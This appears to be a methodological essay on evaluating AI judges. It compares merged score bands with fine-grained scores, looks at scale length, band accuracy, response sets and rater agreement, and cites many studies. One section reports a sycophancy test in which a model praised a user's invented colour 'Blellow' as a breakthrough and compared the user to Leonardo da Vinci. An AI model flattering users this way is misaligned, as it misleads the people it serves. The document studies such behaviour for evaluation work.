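The experts gave the first critique nearly the same scores, but a band edge at one third would split them evenly. Their scores for the second fell in all three bands because they disagreed about the argument. That critique objects that people have a right to choose where they live, and the experts differed over whether anyone defending the policy would already have taken this into account.

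Equal-width bands would also suit these scores badly. The experts found a critique's strength harder to score precisely in the middle of the scale than at the ends. When they disagreed by less than 0.3 in the middle, they occasionally couldn't find a concrete reason. Near the ends, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had a clear reason. This suggests using a wide middle band and narrow ones at the ends. Weighting errors by the raw gap has a related weakness, because it counts a vague difference between 0.4 and 0.6 more than twice as heavily as a clear one between 0.01 and 0.1.

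In one case the researchers merged two dimensions, strength and centrality, rather than neighbouring scores. Experts often disagreed about whether a critique made a strong point about a minor issue or a weak point about a major one. On the approval voting critique, one expert gave 0.67 for strength and 0.50 for centrality, and another gave 0.94 and 0.34. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, so the two experts largely agreed about how much damage the critique did. The researchers therefore compare only the product when they score a judge on the separate dimensions. This removes this source of disagreement without making the rest of the scale coarser.

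They also reduced disagreement by having experts review their ratings. Four to six people rated a test set of 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. On an error measure averaged over several dimensions, their first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. Some of that improvement may be conformity, although the researchers told everyone not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. But Cooper had rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, and this alone reduced her difference from 0.123 to 0.077. A good part of the original disagreement was therefore simple error, which raters can correct by rereading the critiques. Merging score bands would hide such errors without correcting them.

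*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses the dataset to improve a judge. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, for a single digit from 0 to 9, then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, to get a continuous score. The training target was a bell curve centred on the expert's score, so being off by one was penalised much less than being off by five. Their reason, that expert ratings are uncertain, resembles the usual argument for bands. But they allowed for this uncertainty in training and still tested the judge on the fine scores.

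Training reduced the ranking error on new critiques in all five splits tested. In one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and to 0.053 with longer training. For comparison, ordering critiques at random gave an error of 0.173 on the 2025 version of the dataset.

The study does use cut-offs to describe the judge's worst mistakes. In one test set, the expert had given 58 model-written critiques a score of 0.1 or less. The untrained judge gave 29% of them at least 0.9, and the trained judge gave none of them a score that high. Ordinary leniency can't explain a gap of at least 0.8, so these mistakes can't be attributed to the annotator's scoring habits. The fall to zero is weak evidence of better judgment on its own, because lowering every 0.95 to 0.85 would have the same effect. The drop in ranking error is more convincing, because lowering all the scores by the same amount wouldn't change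 their order.

More recent LMCA results also do without bands. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is now the Pearson correlation between the judge's overall ratings and the experts', which measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line. Noise in the experts' ratings limits this score. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), who created the dataset, estimate the limit in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* from how well the experts agree with one another. They calculate that even a judge giving the best possible ratings would score about 85 out of 100.

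## Offering raters fewer options

If raters settled on a fine score in their heads and then chose the band containing it, offering them only a few options would give the same result as merging fine scores afterwards. Studies that merge existing scores, as *ResearchRubrics* does when it reduces three grades to two, can't show whether raters do this.

### A three-point scale and eleven points merged into three

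MeasuringU, a company that studies how people experience websites, reports figures from an experiment Lewis published in 2019. People rated how easy and how useful they found an auto insurance website, each using one scale, with 3, 5, 7 or 11 points, for both ratings. The table merges the answers on the eleven-point scale (0 to 10) into three bands, in two different ways, and compares them with the answers on the three-point scale.

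| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Eleven points merged into 0–3, 4–6, 7–10 | 6% | 11% | 83% |
| Eleven points merged into 0–1, 2–7, 8–10 | 3% | 27% | 70% |

The first set of bands is the obvious choice, but it puts far more answers in the top band than people did when they had only three options. The second set comes closest to the three-point answers, but few analysts would choose it in advance. People with three options seem to have kept the highest for websites they really liked, and many who would have given a 7 on the eleven-point scale probably chose the middle option. Only 54 people used the three-point scale and 61 the eleven-point scale, but the gap of 19 percentage points in the top band is larger than chance would usually produce.

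### Noise and the number of options

People may answer more consistently when they have fewer options to choose from, which would give a short scale an advantage that merging lacks. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) simulated this possibility in *Don’t Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*. In their model, each answer starts from a true value drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The rater perceives this value plus random noise, and evenly spaced thresholds between −2 and 2 turn the result into a score.

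With five options, the thresholds are −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. Ten options keep these four and add five more, one within each of the original bands. So if the noise is the same on both scales, merging ten points into five bands of two gives the same scores as a five-point scale. Merging points and offering fewer options differ only if the number of options affects the noise. In one condition that Sun and colleagues simulated, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 with five options and 0.5 with ten. The table gives the correlation between the true value and the score that follows from the model in each case.

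| | Same noise on both scales (0.25) | More noise with ten options (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-point scale | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Ten points merged into five | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Five-point scale | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Merging lowers the correlation in both columns because it removes detail and leaves the noise in, although two such raters would still match more often. In the right-hand column, offering five options gives a higher correlation than either alternative because the noise never enters the scores.

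In the full simulations, Sun and colleagues found that with constant noise, scores became more reliable as the number of options grew, then levelled off. When noise grew with the number of options, there was a clear best number of options, which depended on how fast the noise grew. In that case, converting a short scale to a 0 to 100 scale also made it much less reliable. They consider growing noise more realistic, since someone who can reliably tell a 1 from a 2 on a five-point scale is unlikely to do so on a hundred-point scale. This is plausible, but they assumed the rates at which noise grows, so the simulations can't establish the best number of options for a real task.

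### What survey researchers found

Survey researchers have argued about the best number of options for about a century, and Maydeu-Olivares, Kramp and colleagues note that there is still no consensus. *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) reports one of the more thorough experiments. In it, 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, rated five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant. Each person did this on eleven scales in random order, ten with 2 to 11 options and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated all the ratings.

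The table gives two measures of reliability. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between people's first and second answers. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to the five questions correlate with one another.

| Options | Test–retest | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
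| 8 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The gains level off at around seven options. None of the differences in alpha was statistically significant. For test–retest reliability, the scales with two and three options were significantly worse than those with six to ten, but the five-point scale didn't differ significantly from any other. The drop from 0.94 with eight or nine options to 0.90 with 101 was also significant, and it is what growing noise would produce. However, people using the 101-point scale wrote down a number instead of circling one, which may explain some of the drop.

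People found the two- and three-point scales the quickest to use but disliked them. When asked how well each scale let them express their feelings, they gave the two-point scale an average of 18 out of 100, the three-point scale 40 and the ten-point scale 76.

Simulations by Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, had similar results. They generated answers to 30 questions for samples of 50 to 500 people and varied the number of options from two to nine. Reliability and validity improved with more options. Both dropped with fewer than four and hardly improved beyond seven, so the researchers put the best number between four and seven.

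*Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?* (Dawes, 2008) examines averages and spread instead of reliability. Interviewers asked three groups of 300, 250 and 185 people the same eight questions by telephone, and each group used a different scale, with five, seven or ten points. After Dawes converted the answers to scores out of ten, the average was the same for the five- and seven-point scales and 0.3 points lower for the ten-point scale (p = 0.04). The spread was similar on all three. A shift of 0.3 points would matter only for items close to a band edge.

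According to MeasuringU, the average person in that experiment used 2.9 different scores on the five-point scale and 4.0 on the ten-point scale, so people used about one more score when they had twice as many options. But all eight questions were about shopping habits, and someone who feels the same way about all of them has no reason to use more of the scale.

There is also some evidence on merging options after rating, and it is more favourable than the model above would lead us to expect. Preston and Colman cite Matell and Jacoby's 1971 study, whose results implied that collapsing long scales to two or three points would not make the scores less reliable or valid. Sun and colleagues cite Schmidt's 2010 study of chronic pain patients, in which merging categories improved the measurements.

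All this applies only loosely to annotators who check AI judges. A survey is reliable if people answer consistently, whether or not two people choose the same number. Surveys also often add up several answers, which restores some of the lost detail. The total of five answers on a three-point scale can take 11 values, while an annotator's single score on that scale can take only three.

### The same items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

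*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* extended the question to AI judges in January 2026. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on three score ranges. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and open-ended questions.

The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, which treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a remainder. The version used here is

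ICC = V(items) / [V(items) + V(raters) + V(remainder)]

where V stands for variance. It is 1 if the raters give identical scores, and it falls when one rater is more lenient than another, which an ordinary correlation ignores. If an annotator scores three items 4, 6 and 8 and a judge scores them 5, 7 and 9, their correlation is 1 but their intraclass correlation is 0.89. If the annotator gives 5, 6 and 7 and the judge 6, 7 and 8, it is only 0.67, because the same one-point offset is larger relative to the differences between the items. Multiplying every score by ten changes nothing, so results on different ranges are comparable.

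The table's first two columns show how reliable each panel's average was. The third compares the average human score with the average model score, and the last gives the mean absolute error between the two as a share of the range.

| Range | Human panel | Model panel | Humans and models | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
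| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The paper concludes that people and models agree best on 0–5. However, raters could give fractions on every range, so the experiment varied the size of the numbers rather than the number of categories. For example, the prompt for the open-ended questions allows one decimal place on 0–5, which makes 51 possible scores, while a 0–10 scale in whole numbers has only 11. The result therefore doesn't show that offering fewer options helps. Fewer options also wouldn't easily explain why 0–100 came so close to 0–5 and 0–10 did worst.

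The paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for these differences. With 150 items, a rough 95% interval around 0.840 runs from 0.79 to 0.88, which includes both of the other results. All three ranges used the same items, so the differences are probably more certain than that interval suggests. Resampling the items would show by how much.

Other results in the paper suggest that 0–5 has a negligible advantage over 0–100. Two of the six models, Gemini and Mistral, agreed with people most on 0–100, and Llama tied. The researchers also reran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Gemini's agreement with people on 0–100 ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, a spread about six times the 0.013 gap between 0–5 and 0–100 in the table.

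The weakness of 0–10 is more consistent, since it did worse than 0–5 for all six models and in all eight reruns. But all these comparisons use the same human scores, so one poor round of human scoring would affect them all, and the men's 0–10 scores show signs of one. The reliability of the six men's average score was 0.904 on 0–5 and 0.898 on 0–100 but only 0.836 on 0–10, while the six women's was at least 0.920 on every range. Agreement with the models also fell much further from 0–5 to 0–10 for the men (0.839 to 0.751) than for the women (0.831 to 0.805). One or two men who used the 0–10 range unusually could have caused much of the dip, so it would be premature to drop ten-point scales because of it.

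The best range also differed by benchmark. The 0–5 range did best on four of the six, and 0–100 did best on sentence similarity. On MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions, 0–10 did best, scoring 0.570, against 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100. With only 25 items per benchmark, a rough interval around 0.517 runs from 0.17 to 0.75. MT-Bench also had the smallest errors on 0–5, at 8.5% of the range, despite having the lowest intraclass correlation. This is probably because its answers were similar in quality, as in the example with 5, 6 and 7.

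The study also measured how consistently each model scored all 5,497 benchmark items across the three ranges. After conversion to a common scale, the average intraclass correlation was 0.958 on moral choices but 0.740 on MT-Bench. So a model's score of 8 out of 10 on an open-ended answer may not correspond to 4 out of 5. Some of this inconsistency comes from randomness, because the models ran at a temperature of 1, and the study doesn't separate that randomness from the effect of changing the range.

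### A finer score from the judge's probabilities

A short scale doesn't have to lose finer detail when the rater is a language model. Before the model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each number on the scale. An evaluator usually keeps only the most likely number, called the mode, but can instead average all the numbers, weighted by their probabilities, as in the training of the conceptual reasoning judge in the previous section.

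Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 45% to a score of 6, 40% to a 7 and 15% to an 8. If the bands are 1–6 and 7–10, the most likely score, 6, falls in the lower band, but the upper band is more likely overall, at 55%. Choosing the most likely score and then converting it to a band can therefore give a different result from adding up the probabilities in each band and choosing the more likely band.

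*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with four judge models on pairs of responses for which people had chosen the better one. A judge earned one point for preferring the same response and half a point for a tie. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, one of the two datasets, for judges that scored each response separately without giving reasoning first.

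| Judge | Method | Scale 1–9 | Scale 1–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mode | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | Mean | 88.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mode | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean | 79.3% | 79.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from ties. On the nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the mean picked the better response 72% of the time. A tie earns half a point, so raising that to an average of 0.72 on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 percentage points, close to the measured gain of 4.0.

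With 99 points instead of nine, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often (20%), and its accuracy fell. The nine-point scale with probabilities was thus more precise than the 99-point scale without them. An evaluator can keep a short scale with a clear description for each level and still get fine-grained scores from the judge, though not from the annotators.

Wang and colleagues found that asking for reasoning first removes much of this detail, because the model settles on one line of argument and then puts nearly all its probability on one score. On a scale rescaled to 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. All four judges date from 2024, and current models usually reason before they answer, so the mean's advantage may now be smaller. The experiment also tested only which response a judge preferred, not whether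 the mean matches annotators' scores or bands more often.

### Recovering detail from written explanations

People can't easily report a probability for every score, but they can explain their choice. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) used GPT-4 to convert raters' choices among four categories into scores from 0 to 100, based on their explanations. The categories were complete, missing minor information, missing major information and missing all information.

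The average rank correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.33 before the conversion and 0.32 after it, so the researchers concluded that their method adds detail without reducing agreement. This result is less surprising given that they converted only the two middle categories, and 85% of the labels were in the other two. They left those two unconverted because the explanations for them rarely contained more detail to use.

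Three experts also converted 145 labels by hand. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 8.1 points. Giving every label in a category the average of GPT-4's scores for that category did almost as well, with an error of 8.4 points. The explanations therefore mainly helped place the four categories on the longer scale and added little detail within them. The experts often disagreed with each other about answers that were missing major information, where pairs of experts differed by an average of 13 to 22 points.

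### Changes to the wording of a rubric

Clearer descriptions of the levels might reduce disagreement without removing any levels. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of adding examples, adding background information, and having the judge score each criterion in a separate prompt. Their rubrics covered essays and how well AI models follow instructions. They kept the length of the scales and the wording of the levels the same, so they did not test whether clearer descriptions help.

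The changes they did test could matter a good deal. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with people's scores for word choice rose from 0.439 to 0.554 when it was given examples, background information and a separate prompt for each criterion. The improvement was statistically significant. It was also larger than any difference between score ranges for a single judge in the study that compared 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, although the two studies measure agreement differently.

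Huynh and colleagues come closest to comparing scale lengths in the instruction-following task. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human annotators was 0.536 for a single overall score from 1 to 5. It was 0.464 when GPT-4o and the annotators answered yes-or-no questions about each response, and 0.167 when GPT-4o answered all the questions in one prompt. But the yes-or-no version also asked about individual requirements instead of overall quality, so the lower correlations can't be attributed to having fewer options.

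## What band accuracy shows and hides about a judge

Band accuracy estimates how often a judge would put an item in the same band as the reference. If each band leads to a different action, that is what an evaluator needs to know. Suppose a monitoring team ignores AI agent sessions that score 1–3, queues those at 4–7 for review and calls an engineer for 8–10. The team calls an engineer for either an 8 or a 9, so there is no reason to penalise a judge for confusing them. Confusing a 7 with an 8 does matter, because it changes whether the team makes the call.

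A judge's band accuracy only holds for a similar mix of items. A judge might match the reference on 95% of harmless sessions and 60% of serious ones. If 90% of sessions are harmless, its band accuracy is 91.5%, but if half of them are serious, it is 77.5%. Reporting accuracy separately for each band avoids this problem and shows whether the judge tends to miss serious cases or raise false alarms.

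Most evaluators also use a judge's scores for other purposes, such as ranking models or tracking an average over time. Band accuracy is a much poorer measure of how well the scores work for those uses.

### Perfect bands and larger errors

The table shows three invented judges scoring ten items whose reference scores run from 1 to 10.

| Reference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
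| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Judge B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Judge C | 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Judge A swaps 3 with 4 and 7 with 8 and is otherwise exact. Judge B gives only 2, 5 or 9. Judge C is exact except that it confuses the best item with the worst.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band accuracy, 1–3, 4–7, 8–10 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
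| Band accuracy, 1–4, 5–8, 9–10 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Band accuracy, 1–2, 3–6, 7–10 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Rank correlation | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

With bands 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, Judge B puts every item in the correct band and Judge A puts four in the wrong one, although Judge B's average error is twice as large. Judge A's errors are all a single point, but each crosses a band boundary. Judge B gives a 5 to an item that should get a 7, which doesn't lower its band accuracy because both scores are in the 4–7 band.

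The monitoring team should prefer Judge B. Someone who wants to find the worst of the ten sessions should prefer Judge A, because Judge B gives the top three the same score. Of the 45 pairs of sessions, Judge A reverses two and Judge B ties 12.

Band accuracy counts a miss by two bands the same as a miss by one. Judge C has higher band accuracy than Judge A, even though Judge C would call an engineer about the most harmless session and not about the catastrophic one.

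Mean absolute error doesn't depend on where the band edges are. It equals the sum, over all nine possible edges, of the share of items that the judge and the reference put on opposite sides. Judge A puts two of the ten items on the wrong side of the edge between 3 and 4, and two on the wrong side of the edge between 7 and 8, so its mean absolute error is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Judge B makes no mistakes at those two edges, but its mistakes at the other seven add up to 0.8. The bands 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10 happen to use the only two edges where Judge A makes mistakes and Judge B makes none.

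### Consistent leniency

A judge that adds a point to every score also gets 100% band accuracy if no item lies just below an edge. Mean absolute error would show that the judge is off by a point, but not in which direction. To find the direction, an evaluator needs the mean difference, which is the average of the judge's score minus the reference score.

The mean difference can't replace the mean absolute error either, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems on German legal cases, reports both for its main judge. The judge was neither lenient nor harsh overall, since its average mark was within 0.01 raw points of the average from human reviewers who marked blind. But on individual solutions it was off by an average of 10.8 raw points, or 2.7 grade points, which is a large error because German law schools mark out of 18 and pass students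 at 4. Kappa between the judge and the reviewers on pass or fail was 0.60.

Leniency does the most harm when it favours one of the systems being compared. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rescored a sample of work that participants had produced with AI models. The gap between the judge's scores and theirs was 0.33 points for work done with GPT models and 0.15 for work done with Claude models. The difference of 0.18 points wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but if it is real, it could decide a close contest between two models, and broad bands would rarely show it.

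### What splitting a scale costs

Statisticians have long warned against splitting a continuous measure in two. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the cost for scores that follow a bell curve. If two measures have a correlation of r and a researcher splits one of them at its median, the correlation falls to about 0.80r. For a split at any point, the multiplier is

e = h / √(p(1 − p))

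where h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut and p is the share of items on one side of it. At the median, h is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so e is 0.798. This is the correlation between the original scores and their own two-band version. Splits further from the middle cost more: the multiplier is 0.76 half a standard deviation away, 0.66 at one standard deviation and 0.52 at one and a half. An edge that picks out only the rare severe cases is therefore especially wasteful for studying what severity is related to.

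Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a judge's sycophancy scores rise with the length of a conversation, and the true correlation is 0.30. With 80 conversations and full scores, the chance of detecting it is 78%. Splitting the scores at the median into two bands lowers that chance to 57%, the same as discarding 30 of the conversations and keeping full scores for the other 50.

Two-band accuracy splits both the judge's scores and the reference scores. Cohen gives a multiplier of 0.637 for two median splits, but this is accurate only for low correlations. The exact result for bell-shaped scores is (2/π) × arcsin(r), which turns a correlation of 0.30 into 0.19 and one of 0.90 into 0.71. Good judges therefore lose proportionally less. The share of matches is

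share of matches = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

so a judge with a correlation of 0.90 matches on 86% of items and one with 0.95 on 90%. The better judge leaves about half as much of the variation in the reference scores unexplained, but its band accuracy is only four percentage points higher. With 100 items, that difference would be easy to miss.

Cohen argues that splitting scores leaves their original noise in place and adds a further error by treating different scores as equal. People who split scores often say their measurements are too crude for a fine scale, which Cohen calls a misconception. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists as a common error the belief that coarse categories are more reliable, though it accepts that broad categories may be the best way to communicate imprecise data. *Discretizing continuous variables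 in nutrition and obesity research* also notes that splitting loses information. Noisy raters match more often in broad bands, but each match gives the evaluator less information.

Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020), in *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, argue that splitting a scale into two categories sometimes works better than using the full scale. The Alda score rates from 0 to 10 how well lithium worked for a patient with bipolar disorder, and researchers usually count 7 or more as a response. The study used 59 raters' scores for 12 case descriptions to measure mutual information, which is how much knowing a rater's score reduces uncertainty about the consensus score. The full scale had higher mutual information at first, but the two-category version had more once the researchers had mixed in enough random ratings. They suggest this happens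 because raters agree more at the top of the scale.

However, merging scores can't increase mutual information, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality. The two-way version could have higher mutual information only because the researchers added the random ratings to each version separately. It pools real ratings from several scores, so the same number of random ones dilutes it less. A weaker form of their argument still seems right. If raters can reliably recognise a score of 7 or more but can't agree on lower scores, a single edge at 7 discards little usable information.

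### Items with more than one defensible score

Bands partly allow for disagreement between people, but a single annotator may also find several scores defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context or the rubric leaves an important term vague. For example, an annotator may think that a comment is toxic if a stranger wrote it and harmless if a friend did. Most rating forms accept only one answer, so the annotator has to pick one, and a judge with the same doubt may pick another.

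Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, and call those answers a response set. In an invented example, two comments are each labeled toxic by 40% of annotators when the annotators have to choose one answer.

| | Sure it is toxic | Sure it is not | Either is reasonable | Say "toxic" if forced | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
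| Second comment | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

Annotators who find either answer reasonable split evenly when they have to choose, so the two comments get identical forced answers. A platform that removes a comment when at least half of annotators could reasonably call it toxic should remove only the second comment. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the full set of answers each annotator finds reasonable from forced answers unless the instructions say what to do when several answers seem reasonable.

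To compare a judge with people, they calculate how often each option appears in the judge's response sets and in the people's, and average the squared differences over the items. They tested this measure and many standard ones on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, fluency and factual consistency, with nine commercial language models as judges. They used each measure to pick the best judge, then checked how well that judge did two practical jobs, filtering content and estimating how common a property is.

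Judges picked by the standard approach performed up to 31% worse than judges picked using response sets. On the toxicity task, in an earlier version of the paper with eight models, Mistral Small's decisions were the most consistent with people's, but it ranked seventh on forced answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced answers, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. On fluency, the judge picked using one standard measure misestimated the share of fluent texts by 28 percentage points more than the best judge did.

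The human response sets in these experiments were simulated because the existing datasets contained only forced answers. The researchers varied the probability that a person who had chosen the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They based the range of probabilities on the judges' behaviour, and for fluency it ran from 0.10 to 0.53. The experiments therefore show how much harm indeterminacy could do, but measuring the actual harm would require real response sets. The researchers also simulated a smaller version, in which people rate only 100 items both ways and the evaluator uses those ratings to adjust the rest, and it worked almost as well.

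Bands and response sets both let more than one score count as correct, but the bands are the same for every item, however ambiguous it is. Suppose the bands are 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, and an annotator thinks an item deserves a 7 or an 8 and writes 7. If the judge gives it an 8, that counts as a miss. If another item clearly deserves a 4 and the judge gives it a 7, that counts as a match. With response sets, both 7 and 8 would be correct for the first item, and only 4 would be correct for the second.

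Response sets take more effort to collect. A ten-point scale allows 1,023 possible sets, or 55 if annotators give only the lowest and highest scores they find reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues didn't test such ranges, and their method doesn't cover scales they treat as continuous, such as 1 to 100. Their simplest recommendation is to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. This resembles a middle band, except that the annotators decide which items belong in it.

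### Agreement along the scale

A judge may be much more accurate at one end of the scale than at the other. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score the emotional support people gave in 64 real conversations, on a scale up to 10. They compared these scores with the supporters' own ratings of how relevant their help was. The rank correlation was 0.40 overall and about 0.62 for the highest-scored conversations, but for the lowest-scored ones the 95% interval included zero. The researchers advise against trusting a ranking of two models that both score between 2 and 6.

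This is thin evidence. If the 64 conversations were split evenly into four groups of 16, a rough interval around 0.62 would run from 0.18 to 0.85. People's ratings of their own help are also an odd standard, and most people gave themselves a 4 or 5 out of 5. Kendall's tau, a stricter measure of rank agreement when there are many ties, was only 0.15 overall.

When Huang and colleagues compared five AI judges on 2,565 scores, the judges disagreed most about items with an average score of about 6, and much less near the ends of the scale. *The Granularity Gap* found a similar pattern when four judges scored 1,200 responses for sycophancy from 1 to 5. The gap between the highest and lowest judge averaged 0.14 points for clean responses, 1.66 for moderately sycophantic ones and 0.63 for severe ones.

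Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because an average can be near the top of a scale only if nearly every judge gives a high score. In Huang and colleagues' data, one judge also seems to have applied one of the nine criteria in reverse, since its scores ran opposite to the main judge's. This would produce middling averages from very different scores. But middling items are probably also harder to score. The experts who rated philosophical critiques for the LMCA dataset had the same trouble in the middle of their scale.

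A band edge in the middle of the scale tends to fall among the items that raters find hardest, which lowers band accuracy. With a wide middle band, most disagreements about those items count as matches, even though the judge is just as uncertain about them.

### A 95.9% match rate and the scores behind it

*The Granularity Gap* also shows that agreement on yes-or-no verdicts can reveal little about a judge's finer scores. Its judge matched people's verdicts on 95.89% of 73 responses, with a kappa of 0.78 (95% interval 0.42 to 1.00). But the rank correlation between the judge's severity scores and the average human scores was only 0.23, so using those scores to find the most sycophantic responses would have worked only a little better than using a random order. The paper warns that the kappa is evidence about the verdicts, not the severity scores.

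The correlation of 0.23 may be lower than the judge would achieve on ordinary responses, because the sample favoured hard cases on which the judge's three votes had differed. The human raters were also a weak standard, since they were the author and four people he knew, three of them relatives.

Merging explains only a small part of the gap between verdicts and scores. The judge scores sycophancy and refusal separately, and its verdict depends only on refusal. In one test, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked the model to call it a breakthrough. The model did so and compared the user to Leonardo da Vinci. The judge gave the response the worst possible score for sycophancy, but the response still passed because there was nothing harmful to refuse. Of the 8,830 responses in the full study, 1,658 passed with a sycophancy score of 3 or more.

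Over all the responses, the two-band refusal verdict accounts for 29% of the variation in the sycophancy scores. The full refusal scale could account for at most 35%, so merging it into two bands lost no more than six percentage points. The other 65 points are unexplained because refusing a request and not flattering the user are different things. More bands would hardly have helped, and the judge needed a separate check on sycophancy.

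A comparison with a second AI judge, DeepSeek V3, shows that agreement on verdicts can rise while agreement on severity falls. When the tested models had no special instructions, the two judges gave the same verdict on 85% of responses, and their severity scores correlated at 0.67. When the models had elaborate instructions to resist false claims, the judges gave the same verdict on 98% of responses, but the correlation fell to 0.30. Over 99% of responses passed with those instructions, which made it easy to agree on the verdict.

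### Keeping the fine scores

An evaluator who keeps the fine scores can put off choosing bands until someone needs a verdict, and ten scores can be merged into bands in 511 ways. Apollo Research scores severity from 1 to 10 partly so that a monitor's users can choose their own threshold.

A long scale in the prompt doesn't guarantee fine scores. The rubric in *The Granularity Gap* describes levels 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 and 4. The four judges gave a 2 or a 4 in only 0.8% to 3.3% of their sycophancy votes, so the five-point scale was in practice a three-point scale. Judge B in the invented example has the same limitation. It gives only 2, 5 and 9, so an edge between 5 and 6 can't separate the 6s and 7s from the 5s.

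### What to report beside band accuracy

To interpret band accuracy, a reader first needs to know where the band edges are, why they were chosen, and whether the evaluator fixed them before comparing any scores. The reader also needs the distributions of the judge's scores and the reference scores, because they determine how well a judge could do by guessing. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated how actionable some AI-written advice was, and their average rating was 4.61 out of 5. With bands 1–3 and 4–5, nearly every item would probably land in the top band. This lack of variation also affects rank correlation, which was 0.53 in this case and not statistically significant. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of scores.

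Agreement between people is the natural comparison for a judge, but only if it uses the same bands. Comparing a judge's band accuracy with the exact agreement of two annotators would make the judge look better than it is. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems should respond to health misinformation, sorts all scores into half-point bands. Three doctoral students in health informatics scored replies, and their agreement with each other, measured with a chance-corrected coefficient called Scott's pi, was between 0.63 and 0.78. For overall quality, the judge's agreement with the students' average was somewhat lower, at 0.55. This comparison may still favor the judge, because the average of three people is a less noisy standard than one person.

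The judge's band accuracy in that study was 73%. With a pi of 0.55, this implies chance agreement of about 40%, so most of the scores must have fallen into two or three bands. The paper also reports a mean absolute error of 0.23 points, 87% of scores within half a point and a rank correlation of 0.72. The judge looks more useful by these figures than by its band accuracy, because most of its misses must have been small. A mean difference would show whether it was lenient.

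When human annotators agree almost perfectly, an evaluator can't attribute a judge's errors to disagreement among them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the lowest correlation between any two of the nine annotators was 0.94.

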